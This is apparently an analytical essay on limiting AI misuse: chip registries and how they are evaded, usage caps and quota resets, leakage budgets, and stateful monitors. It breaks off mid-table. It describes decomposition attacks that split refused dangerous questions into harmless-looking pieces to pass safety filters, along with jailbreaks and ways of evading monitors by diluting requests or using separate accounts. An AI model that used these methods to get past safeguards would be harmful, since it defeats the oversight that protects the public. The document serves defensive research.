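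Chips also allow much of the accounting that doesn't work for weights. A stolen chip leaves an empty slot, and an owner who hands one over no longer has it. Two groups can't both use all of the same chip's time. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in solution because inspectors can count them exactly, as they count sealed fuel assemblies at a power reactor. Ansari rates a chip registry as achievable in the near term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

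*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes several ways to evade a count of chips, including secret factories, undeclared machines in declared factories, and factories that report fewer chips than they make. A cheat could also divert chips from a data centre or in transit, or claim to have melted chips and keep them. To prevent false scrapping, Baker suggests making owners store old chips until they are unusable or obsolete before destroying them. The same approach would not work for plutonium, which stays usable in a bomb for far longer than anyone could reasonably store it.

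Inspectors would still have to decide how many missing chips matter. The number is large for training frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Toner, a policy researcher who criticises the nuclear approach, writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the clusters used to train them may contain hundreds of thousands of leading chips.

Running a finished model takes far fewer. Suppose a model's weights consist of a trillion numbers, each stored in one byte. The file is 1,000 GB, which fits in the memory of 13 chips with 80 GB each. With half a byte per number, usually at some cost in quality, seven chips would do. (The model also needs some working memory, so these are minimums.)

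Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and inspectors want a 90% chance of finding at least one gap. Under the IAEA's formula for sampling containers, they need to check about 46 places at random if 5,000 chips are missing, but about 16,200 if only 13 are missing. A chip count can therefore support a limit on training large models with few checks, but it is a poor way to stop someone with stolen weights from running them.

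Even a gap of 5,000 chips might be hard to trace. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a state with the chips could probably hide a cluster of that size, and could combine several such clusters for training. It therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. It also cites a trend of chips doing about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, the same computing needs a quarter of the power after three years.

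Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm, whereas nuclear inspectors know roughly how large their errors are.

Chips also differ from uranium in that they make model weights without becoming part of them, so they are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Once training is over, taking away the chips doesn't take away the model, and the same chips can be used to train another.

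### For and against the nuclear comparison

Critics rejected the comparison with nuclear governance early. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argued that the two technologies differ so much that the nuclear model "would not work at all well for AI". AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) made a fuller case based on three differences.

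One difference is that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is in weapons, while businesses in almost every sector can use AI. This makes strict limits on AI expensive, but not necessarily impossible. It is also a weaker objection to limiting particular hazardous capabilities than to limiting AI as a whole.

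Another difference is that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat it, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If that is right, AI has no natural equivalent of the significant quantity, and any threshold will be partly arbitrary. The argument is weaker for some kinds of misuse. For example, a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen poses a danger that a slightly worse model, which leaves the novice stuck halfway, does not.

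The most serious objection in the AI Frontiers commentary is that AI has no input that suppliers can reliably keep from others. The commentary cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and predicts that Chinese firms will catch up in making their own. Export controls also give those firms a reason to try. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which generally favours governing AI through computing power, gives a similar warning about US controls and adds that customers may move to the cloud providers least able to monitor them.

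The scale of chip smuggling is disputed. Ansari quotes Belfield's view that most assessments find the diversion "relatively small and insignificant", and that China is years if not decades from making such chips independently. Other work that Ansari reviews describes Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Large-scale smuggling would show that today's export controls don't track chips after their sale, but it wouldn't prove that a registry with inspections couldn't track them, since nuclear exporters would also lose track of material without inspectors. Domestic production is the harder problem because the registry would need the cooperation of the country it was meant to constrain.

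Toner makes an objection that would hold even if every chip were registered. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. Training a frontier model costs more each year, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls once someone has reached it. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

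Toner writes that AI that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. She gives no measurements for that interval, which probably varies a good deal between tasks. Ansari reports a change in the same direction, with developers now able to produce open-weight models with strong reasoning abilities using a fraction of the computing power their predecessors took. One analyst he cites concludes that this has made the European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations in training, "structurally obsolete". Another found that models well below such thresholds can still pose significant risks, and that lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses.

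Adapting a finished model for a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used in its original training, so a chip limit that constrains the first developer may not constrain people who modify the model's published weights.

The evidence on spreading out the training itself is less clear. Ansari cites work reporting that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, but it is uncertain whether the method can keep up with frontier models. Dividing a run among cloud providers is another way to avoid notice. According to one analysis, someone could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each.

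Hatz defends the nuclear comparison by arguing that an analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, since we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't make chips any more comparable to plutonium.

The other reply, which Toner reports having heard, is that defenders with the newest models could protect themselves against attackers who have only older ones. Limiting the spread of old capabilities would then matter less. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. It is more plausible for software, where a defender can find and repair a flaw before an attacker reaches it, than for biology, where a better model might help design a vaccine but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it.

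## Budgets on what a model's answers reveal

Providers that sell access to a model already cap each account's requests, tokens and spending, but none of these is a good measure of how much dangerous knowledge a customer has gained.

### Caps on requests, tokens and spending

Anthropic sorts organisations that connect their own software to Claude into tiers. Its *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500 for the lowest standard tier and $1,000 and $200,000 for the next two. Larger customers negotiate their own terms and have no monthly cap. An organisation that reaches its cap has to wait until the next month or ask for a higher limit. OpenAI's *Rate limits* listed a similar range in September 2026, from $100 a month for new customers to $200,000 for those who had paid the company $1,000.

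A spending counter adds up the cost of each request, and the service compares the total with the limit before it answers the next one. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes such a counter for companies that route their requests through Cloudflare's gateway. Each company chooses a fixed or rolling time window. With a fixed window, the total resets to zero at set times, while a rolling window always covers the most recent period, such as the last seven days.

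If a limit of 700 answers resets each week, a customer can use 700 just before the reset and another 700 just after it. A rolling window prevents this, but both kinds of limit refill, so neither caps the total number of answers a customer can get over time.

Cloudflare records the cost of a request only after the request finishes, so a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit. A small overshoot that hardly matters on a bill could matter a great deal for dangerous answers, so a safety budget would have to count each answer against the limit before the model sends it.

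Anthropic's per-minute limits refill continuously. If the allowance holds at most *C* tokens and refills at *r* tokens a minute, an organisation can use at most *C* + *rT* tokens in *T* minutes. In the lowest standard tier, an organisation can get 100,000 output tokens a minute from Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, and at $40 per million tokens, it would reach the monthly $500 limit in about two hours.

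These caps are still far too loose to restrict dangerous knowledge. Suppose a question takes 500 tokens and its answer takes 1,000 (roughly 750 words). One exchange with Fable 5.2 would cost 4.4 cents, so a $500 monthly cap would allow about 11,000 exchanges. A customer who needed only six answers would spend 26 cents.

Lowering the caps wouldn't fix this, because an answer's cost has little to do with its danger. Translating a novel costs far more than a short answer that supplies the missing step in making a weapon. Anthropic also doesn't count cached text, which its service has already processed, toward the limit on input tokens. That is reasonable for managing computing load, but cached text can be as useful to an attacker as new text.

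Both companies list preventing misuse as a reason for their limits, but OpenAI's example is someone flooding the service with requests. The other reasons are sharing capacity fairly, keeping the service stable and protecting customers from accidental bills. Limits may also slow a customer who is collecting answers to train an imitation model. Both companies automatically raise a customer's limits as usage grows, which is the opposite of an access budget. OpenAI's advice to developers who build products on its models is closer to a safety measure. It recommends that they cap each user's usage and block or manually review anyone who exceeds the cap.

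Anthropic's *Understanding usage and length limits* compares a subscriber's allowance to a "conversation budget", but the allowance resets every five hours and every week, and subscribers can buy more. Woolf (2026), in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*, gives commercial reasons for the two periods. The five-hour limit spreads the load on the servers, and the weekly limit stops people from using a month's allowance in a day and then cancelling.

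Resets are sensible for a limit that manages demand, but a limit on dangerous knowledge would be worthless if customers could buy a reset. OpenAI often resets usage limits for Codex, its coding agent. Woolf counted six resets in two weeks in July 2026. In April the company reset everyone's limits to celebrate reaching three million weekly users, according to Business Today's *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users*. In June it offered extra resets to subscribers who invited friends, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kicks off the AI price wars with flexible rate-limit resets*. Subscribers can also pay for a reset, as OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets* explains.

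### Measuring what an answer reveals

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose counting leakage instead, which is the amount by which a model's answers raise a user's confidence in dangerous knowledge. Take a dangerous question with a known correct answer. If the user's confidence in that answer is *p*₀ before talking to the model and *p* afterwards, then

leakage = *p* log(*p*/*p*₀)

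The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. Using natural logarithms gives leakage in nats. Someone guessing between four options starts with a probability of 0.25, and if the model's answers raise that to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15 nats. Complete certainty would give ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, the maximum from a start of 0.25.

The logarithm is multiplied by the final confidence *p* because it would be a poor measure of danger alone. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so their logarithms are equal, but the person at 0.009 still almost certainly has the wrong answer. Multiplying by *p* gives 1.98 nats for the first rise and 0.02 for the second. Leakage can be negative if the model misleads the user. For example, a fall from 0.25 to 0.1 gives −0.09 nats.

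Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on models available in 2024. A small model played the attacker, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B answered its questions from behind safety filters. The attacker tried to answer 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test that researchers use as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filter flagged all of these questions as unsafe when they were asked directly, so the attacker used decomposition, typically asking six harmless-looking questions and combining the answers.

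In biology, the average leakage was 0.95 nats for one attacking model and 0.59 for another. In chemistry it was 0.48 and 0.38. A single rise from 0.25 to about 0.81 would score 0.95 nats. The filters raised at most about one flag for every three attacks. A jailbreak, which is meant to trick the model into answering the forbidden question itself, leaked less on average in all four comparisons, though in one of the chemistry comparisons the difference could easily have been chance.

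These scores show that answers that each pass a filter can quickly add up. To interrupt a typical attack, a cap would have had to be below six answers. The scores don't show that six answers would enable a novice to make a weapon, because they come from a small model rather than a person, and choosing the right option out of four is much easier than carrying out a laboratory procedure.

### Adding up leakage over many answers

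A model may answer the same question differently each time, so Glukhov and colleagues set limits on expected leakage, the average over the answers it might give. Suppose that no single answer has an expected leakage above *e*, whatever the question and whichever attacker asks it, from a set of attackers the provider has considered. Then for *k* answers,

expected total leakage ≤ *ke* + *R*

In words, the total is at most the number of answers times the cap on each, plus a term *R* for dependence between the answers. To get *R*, take each answer from the second onwards, measure how much it has in common with the earlier ones once the dangerous fact is held fixed, and add up the results:

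*R* = Σ *I*(*Yⱼ*; *Y*₁, …, *Yⱼ*₋₁ | *X*), for *j* = 2 to *k*

*Yⱼ* is the *j*th answer, *X* is the dangerous fact, and *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. A total budget of 1 nat, at 0.01 nats per answer, allows 100 answers if *R* is zero but only 60 if *R* is 0.4 nats.

The extra term is zero when the answers are independent of each other given the dangerous fact. In the paper's example, there is one true value, and the model computes every answer from that value alone by a fixed rule.

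Many real answers don't meet this condition. Suppose the secret is the code to a safe. One answer reveals that the code is 17 more than the owner's house number, and another gives the house number. Either answer alone is almost useless to a thief who knows nothing about the owner, but together they reveal the code. The leakage per answer is close to zero, so *ke* is too, and nearly all of the total is in *R*. This is true even if the model gives the same two answers every time, because the thief didn't already know the house number.

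Decomposition relies on answers that complete each other in this way. The theorem allows for such answers but sets no upper limit on *R*, so a provider that budgeted by *ke* alone could badly underestimate what a determined user had learned.

Deducting the same amount from the budget for every answer also fits poorly with leakage, which is spread unevenly over a conversation. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) studied an adversary observing systems of several AI agents that held protected information. In one group of 970 runs, the adversary obtained 311 protected values within 20 steps. About 60% of them came out between the first and third steps, but another 69 appeared in the last ten, so a cap of ten steps would have prevented only 22% of the disclosures. The proportions may be quite different for weapons knowledge, since the secrets in this study were data held by the agents.

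If the provider knows how much each answer leaks, it can also work out how few answers an attacker could manage with. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives the minimum as

*N* = log(1/error rate) / leakage per query

An attacker who wants an error rate of 1% needs 6.64 bits of information from the model's answers. That takes at least 67 queries if each reveals 0.1 bits, or at least 12 if each reveals 0.6 bits. In tests on seven language models, the number of queries that attacks needed closely followed this relationship. Showing users the model's reasoning, or the raw scores behind its choice of words, added about 0.5 bits per query and cut the median number of queries for a jailbreak from thousands to tens.

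These attacks targeted a model's safeguards and hidden instructions, and the same rates may not apply to biology. But the result suggests that a budget needs to account for what the provider displays with each answer. A budget of 50 queries might be strict for a service that hides the model's reasoning but far too generous for one that shows it.

### Withholding answers at random

Glukhov and colleagues also designed a mechanism that keeps each answer's expected leakage below the cap. The provider first estimates *L*, the most that any single answer could be expected to leak. It then returns the model's real answer with probability

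*t* = min(*e*/*L*, 1)

and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank. If the worst single answer leaks 0.5 nats and the cap is 0.01, *t* is 0.02, so users get 2% of the answers and 98% of their requests come back blank.

If a blank is worth nothing to an honest user, the service keeps only a fraction *t* of its value, or 2% in this example. The provider could restrict the mechanism to sensitive subjects, but it would then have to recognise those subjects, and the questions in a decomposition attack look harmless.

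Because the cap applies to an average, some attackers will get more than the capped amount. An attacker who makes 100 attempts will get two real answers on average, which at 0.5 nats each use up the budget of 1 nat. The attacker has an 87% chance of getting at least one real answer, which may be enough, and could get it on the first try.

A limit of two real answers per user would keep the expected leakage to the same 1 nat, ignoring dependence, and an honest user with one question would get a reply immediately. An advantage of the random mechanism is that it doesn't depend on earlier requests, so opening a new conversation doesn't weaken it. But the bound on total leakage still depends on *k*, and to limit *k* the provider has to count each person's requests.

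Using fresh randomness for every request also lets users ask again until an answer gets through. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) measured a similar effect with business data. In its test, 60 simulated firms each asked a language model 16 questions about the same product, with their prices and costs disguised. When the firms used a new random disguise for each question, an attacker who linked the questions recovered more of the hidden numbers as the questions accumulated. Recovery stayed near the level for a single question when a firm reused one disguise throughout.

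A provider could likewise make the random choice once for each question and reuse it. Repeating the question would then reveal nothing new, but a user could reword it, so the provider would have to recognise the new wording as the same question.

The mechanism also assumes that the safe replies leak nothing, which may be hard to achieve. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a model can correctly refuse to reveal a secret in its instructions or memory while its harmless outputs still carry some information about the secret. Blanks could also leak information, because if the provider withheld answers only on sensitive subjects, a run of blanks would show an attacker which subjects those were.

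A better mechanism could avoid some of this waste, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every mechanism that keeps to the cap. An honest user can learn a lot from an answer only if what the user wants to know is largely separate from the dangerous fact, or if the answer makes a would-be attacker more confident in some harmless conclusion. If a vaccine researcher needs exactly the same fact as a weapon-maker, and the answer doesn't make the weapon-maker more confident in a harmless conclusion, the researcher can learn at most *e* from it, the same as the weapon-maker.

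### Privacy budgets

Privacy researchers have nearly two decades of experience with budgets of this kind. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person in a dataset. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person, and any set *S* of possible results, the algorithm *A* must satisfy

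P(*A*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*A*(*D′*) in *S*) + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for rare failures. A low ε means the results would look much the same with or without any one person's data.

A survey method from 1965 shows how this works. Before answering an embarrassing yes-or-no question, each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, they flip again and let the second flip decide their answer. People whose true answer is yes say "yes" 75% of the time, and people whose true answer is no say "yes" 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Glukhov and colleagues based their random withholding on a later version of this method.

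The total privacy loss from several releases is at most the sum of their budgets. Two releases with budgets of 1 and 2 have a combined privacy loss of at most 3, even if the analyst chose the second question after seeing the first result. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (2021) notes that more advanced accounting gives totals that grow more slowly than the simple sum. The calculation needs no term for dependence between releases, because the guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows and the algorithm adds new noise to each release. Leakage of dangerous knowledge does not add up this way, as the example of the safe shows.

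The organisation that holds a dataset usually keeps one ledger for it, and every analyst draws on the same budget, so two analysts gain nothing by colluding. A model provider could in principle keep one ledger for each dangerous fact, but millions of customers would exhaust its budget almost at once. The provider therefore has to keep a ledger for each user, and a user with several accounts gets several budgets.

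In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) examined the system Apple used to collect data on matters such as which emojis people type. They found that it stored the remaining privacy budget in a database on the user's own Mac, which anyone with administrator rights could open. Storing it there is defensible because the budget protects the computer's owner. But a budget on dangerous answers has to restrain the user, so the provider must keep it.

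Apple set a strict limit on each item, with an ε of 1 or 2, but its system allowed a total loss of up to 16 a day across four kinds of data. The budget renewed every day, so the permitted total after a year was 5,840. An ε of 1 allows the probability of a result to differ by a factor of 2.7, while an ε of 16 allows a factor of almost nine million. Tang and colleagues asked Apple to set meaningful limits on the loss over a device's lifetime as well as per day.

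Companies have a practical reason to reset budgets, since a system whose budget never resets eventually has to stop. According to *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024), analysts rarely arrive with one fixed question. They explore, which can take dozens of queries, and the privacy loss grows very quickly. One suggestion is to keep counting after the budget runs out and try to slow the growth. But a total of, say, 50 may be acceptable for one pattern of use and unacceptable for another, so the running total may be a poor measure of actual harm.

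A daily reset also has some justification in principle. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* describes guarantees that cover the data a person contributes in one period, such as a day. A new budget each day makes sense if each day's data are new. That reasoning doesn't apply to a method for growing a pathogen, because the method stays the same and the user remembers earlier answers. Knowledge of a software flaw, however, loses most of its value once defenders have repaired the flaw, so a provider could reasonably stop counting answers about it then.

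### Obstacles to a leakage budget

The provider doesn't know what a user already believes. The formula needs the starting confidence *p*₀, and the same budget has very different effects at different starting points:

| Confidence at the start | After 0.1 nats | After 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 19% |
| 25% | 34% | 83% |
| 50% | 59% | 100% (takes only 0.69 nats) |

A budget of 1 nat constrains users less the closer they already are to a weapon. It would keep a complete novice fairly ignorant, but it would let someone who began at 25% become quite sure, and it wouldn't restrict someone who began at 50% at all.

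Glukhov and colleagues account for not knowing what an attacker already believes by planning for the worst attacker in a set of possible ones. If the provider limits leakage by withholding answers at random, this can mean withholding almost all of them. For example, an answer that took a novice from 0.1% confidence to certainty would leak 6.9 nats of information, so under a cap of 0.01 nats the provider could return only about one answer in 690.

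There is also no agreed scale of danger. Nats measure confidence, so a nat about a textbook detail counts the same as a nat about the step at which most attempts fail. Nuclear inspectors can use 8 kg of plutonium as a benchmark because physicists know roughly what a bomb requires. Experts would have to list and weight the dangerous questions for a leakage budget, and the list itself would be useful to attackers.

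A provider can also make its own record look better through its choice of questions. Cyffers describes a similar practice in privacy research, where some researchers report a low ε after first training a model on public data that overlap with the private data. She argues that ε is hard to choose because privacy risk is hard to judge in general, and that any rigorous alternative would have the same problem. That is a fair defence of measuring leakage, but a provider would still have to choose a number.

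Leakage also doesn't measure work that the model does for the user. An experienced hacker may already know how to write an exploit and ask a model to write it to save two weeks. This help is substantial, but the leakage is close to zero because the hacker's confidence in any fact barely changes. A leakage budget is therefore better suited to biology and chemistry, where missing knowledge may hold someone back, than to cyberattacks.

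Keeping separate budgets for separate subjects would at least keep a biologist from losing access because of questions about network security. The counting would be easy, since Cloudflare's gateway can already keep a separate budget for each value of a label that a company attaches to its requests, and the label could be a subject. Attaching the right label is harder. A provider could start with the classifiers it already runs, count the answers they mark as sensitive, and never refill the allowance. That would limit people who ask openly about dangerous subjects, but it would do much less about decomposition, because most of the attacks in Glukhov and colleagues' tests would have added nothing to the count.

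Honest experts remain the hardest case for a leakage budget. Checking a fact they are already confident about uses little of the budget, because someone who is 95% sure of a fact can gain at most 0.05 nats by checking it. But the provider can't see that confidence, and an attacker can claim it. When an expert needs a new fact, the answer reveals as much as it would to an attacker who needs the same one, so the provider can't tell them apart with any formula based on the answers alone.

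## Monitoring a user's requests over time

Stateful monitoring means judging a request together with the user's earlier ones, which can help a provider tell an expert from an attacker. Unlike an access budget, it sets no fixed cap, so most people can ask as much as they like. The provider steps in only when a group of requests looks dangerous.

### How a stateful monitor works

A stateful monitor stores each request as text or as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning and lets software compare requests quickly. When a new request arrives, the monitor retrieves earlier ones that may be related. Depending on the design, these are the same user's latest requests, the same user's most suspicious requests, or similar requests from anyone. A classifier or a language model then scores the group. If the score is above a threshold, the provider can warn the user, refuse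 the request, restrict or ban the account, or ask a person to review the case.

Weak signals from separate requests can add up to strong evidence, as small losses do in cumulative-sum tests for missing plutonium. Unlike amounts of plutonium, requests can mean something together that none of them means alone, so a good monitor has to interpret them as a group as well as add up their scores.

The main reason to monitor a user's requests over time is decomposition, in which the user splits a harmful task into separate requests. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets and might ask separately about tickets' security features, printing images at home, photos for online listings, and resale websites.

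Better models may make decomposition more useful to attackers. Liao and colleagues split 600 harmful goals into harmless-looking questions, put them to several models, and had other models judge which combined answers would help most with each goal. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to give more helpful answers. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model, but its combined answers still compared well with those of the other models. Partial answers may therefore be a poor compromise if a user can collect many of them.

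The same paper proves a bound on this effect. Take the probability that the combined answers to *k* harmless-looking questions add up to something forbidden. For a real model, this differs from the probability for a perfect model of the training data by at most

√(*k*Δ/2)

Here Δ is the real model's average excess loss per answer, in nats, which measures how much worse it predicts the answers than the perfect model would. With five questions and an excess loss of 0.02 nats, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.22. With an excess loss of 0.4 nats, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The excess loss on long answers could easily be above 0.4 nats, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem.

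### Testing with hard questions that models refuse

To test a monitor, researchers need tasks for which an attacker would want a guarded model. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue that most existing tests don't meet this requirement, because weak open-weight models can already answer many of the questions and guarded models don't refuse others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Glukhov and colleagues had used to measure leakage.

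Their alternative, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, starts from WMDP. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite its questions into more dangerous ones, which gave 4,800 candidates, and then filtered them:

- They kept 4,042 questions on which several strong models, all willing to answer, agreed.
- They kept the 1,227 of those that Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused.
- They kept only questions that weaker models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 in biology. (They also made a set of cybersecurity questions.)

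The answer that strong models agree on is treated as the correct answer, so a mistake they all shared would count as right. The biology set is also small, so each question is worth two percentage points. But the set does seem to measure difficulty, because across ten models, scores on the new questions had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions.

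Brown and colleagues define uplift on a set of tasks *T* as

Δ(*T*) = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak)

where *r*(attack) is the share of tasks the attacker completes with help from the strong model, and *r*(weak) is the share the weak model completes alone. (This Δ is unrelated to the excess loss above.) When asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer to only 1.3% of the biology questions, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model split up the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, the score rose to 50.6%. If the weak model had scored 20% alone, the uplift would be about 31 percentage points. The gains were smaller on the cybersecurity questions.

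These results, like the leakage scores, come from multiple-choice questions, and the models date from 2025. Refusing the whole question did not stop the attacker from getting the answer in pieces, which is the finding that matters for testing monitors.

### One prompt compared with one user

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector could tell the pieces of refused questions from the pieces of ordinary WMDP questions. They scored the detector by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

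Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on single prompts from decomposition attacks and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After further training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.76 on the decomposition prompts and 0.89 on jailbreaks. The second test is easier than real use, because a provider wouldn't have training examples that match the next attacker's prompts so closely.

A monitor could instead examine each user's most recent requests. This works when many of them are harmful, but a user can easily evade it by spreading harmful requests among harmless ones. Suppose eight of a user's 400 requests belong to a harmful task and are evenly spaced. The last 50 requests would include only one of them.

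Brown and colleagues therefore kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and gave them together to a classifier. With the trained Llama Guard as the classifier, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, was worse at classifying single prompts but better at detecting patterns across them, and its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

Diluting the harmful requests still raised false alarms considerably for every classifier tested. A single-prompt detector picks the 30 prompts in the collection, and the user's history helps only if it picks the right ones. In the example above, if that detector wrongly flagged 10% of the 392 harmless requests as suspicious, 39 of them would be candidates for the 30 places along with the eight harmful ones.

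The results also depend on the assumption that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one identity. Brown and colleagues argue that opening new accounts takes effort for attackers and may itself look suspicious.

### Finding the requests that belong together

Liao and colleagues propose a defence that searches a bank of past requests for the few most similar to the new one, then gives these and the new request to a language model. The model infers what task the requests might serve and classifies that task as harmful or harmless.

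Ordinary search is poorly suited to this because it finds requests on the same topic, while the pieces of one plan can be about different topics, such as printing and resale websites. The researchers trained a small model to place requests from the same task close together. On reworded requests, its ten best matches included an average of 65% of the other pieces of the same task, compared with 59% for the next best model, which was more than 25 times larger.

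Training the small retrieval model improved detection moderately. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and five retrieved requests, the system identified 77% of the harmful cases, up from 69% before training. The share of its harmful verdicts that were correct fell slightly, from 92% to 91%. The number of retrieved requests mattered more, since retrieving only one gave 50% detection. A larger judge, Qwen3 14B, made fewer false accusations but identified only 59% of the harmful cases.

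Those tests used a bank made up entirely of pieces from split tasks. In a harder test, the researchers mixed the pieces with 50,000 messages from real conversations. The best match still came from the right task 96% of the time, so the unrelated messages reduced accuracy only slightly. Adding five similar requests from other tasks for each piece cut this to 77%. When the researchers added further competing tasks, the five retrieval models they compared were right for 88% to 96% of harmless pieces but only 51% to 62% of harmful ones.

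Liao and colleagues present the method as a way to choose cases for closer attention, not as a complete defence. They don't know how common such attacks are. They also warn that the method might combine unrelated past requests into an apparently harmful plan and block an honest user. For example, a biology teacher who also writes thrillers could have made harmless requests that look dangerous together.

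### Monitoring across accounts

Some newer monitors compare requests from different accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) emphasises that a monitor can only connect information available to it. Unlinked accounts therefore limit any design that follows individual users.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does not use identities. The system makes two embeddings of each request, one for its literal meaning and one for the harmful goal it might serve. If the literal meaning nearly matches that of an earlier request, the system gives the new request the same verdict, which keeps common innocent questions from repeatedly triggering alarms. Otherwise, it blocks the request if its possible goal is close enough to that of any earlier one.

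TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of harmful tasks, with false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, the first block came at request 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring three matching earlier requests before blocking lowered detection to 51%. In a separate test against an automated attacker, TwinGate reduced the attacker's success rate from 99% to 9%, or to 18% when the attacker knew exactly how the system worked.

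TwinGate's false-alarm rate of 0.2% is per request. If errors were independent, a customer who sent 100 harmless requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block, and one who sent 1,000 would have an 86% chance. That might be tolerable if a blocked customer only has to rephrase a question, but it would be far too high if each block led to a ban. TwinGate couldn't impose bans anyway, because it doesn't know who sent each request.

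*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a different approach on AI agents doing cybersecurity tasks. An ordinary monitor scores each conversation, and software groups similar conversations from all accounts. A language model reads several of these conversations together only when one looks suspicious or enough evidence has built up in its group. This adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

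With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor detected 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly interrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with a false-alarm rate in the same range detected 75% of attacks. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor detected 66% of attacks and the ordinary one detected 55%, while both wrongly interrupted about 1.5% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a stream with 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations would produce about 400 false alarms.

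Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. Their attacks showed that it kept ambiguous conversations in the groups too long, which caused false alarms. In response, the researchers removed duplicates and showed the language model only the most suspicious evidence. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same trick even after switching accounts.

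### When the monitor should act

A monitor that accumulates evidence also needs a way to determine when there is enough to raise a flag. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) examined this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using simulated conversations between users and AI agents. They checked whether a monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and its completion of the harmful goal.

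With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that read the whole conversation flagged 96% of decomposition attacks, while one that read only the latest message flagged 78%. But the whole-conversation monitor's first flag fell within the marked period in only 17% of attacks, compared with 33% for the latest-message monitor. The best design reached 50%, but this figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the design's threshold on the test data. Most of the badly timed flags came too early.

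Early flags may be acceptable when the harm lies in the answers, because a provider can't take an answer back. But they are weak grounds for punishing someone. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found that many came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and that one followed a conversation with no harmful content. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step.

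One AI model wrote all the agents' messages in this test, so real conversations could give different rates. Still, the results support setting a much higher threshold for banning a user than for withholding an answer.

### Why most flags are wrong

The false-alarm rates in these tests are not directly comparable because they count different things:

| Monitor | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
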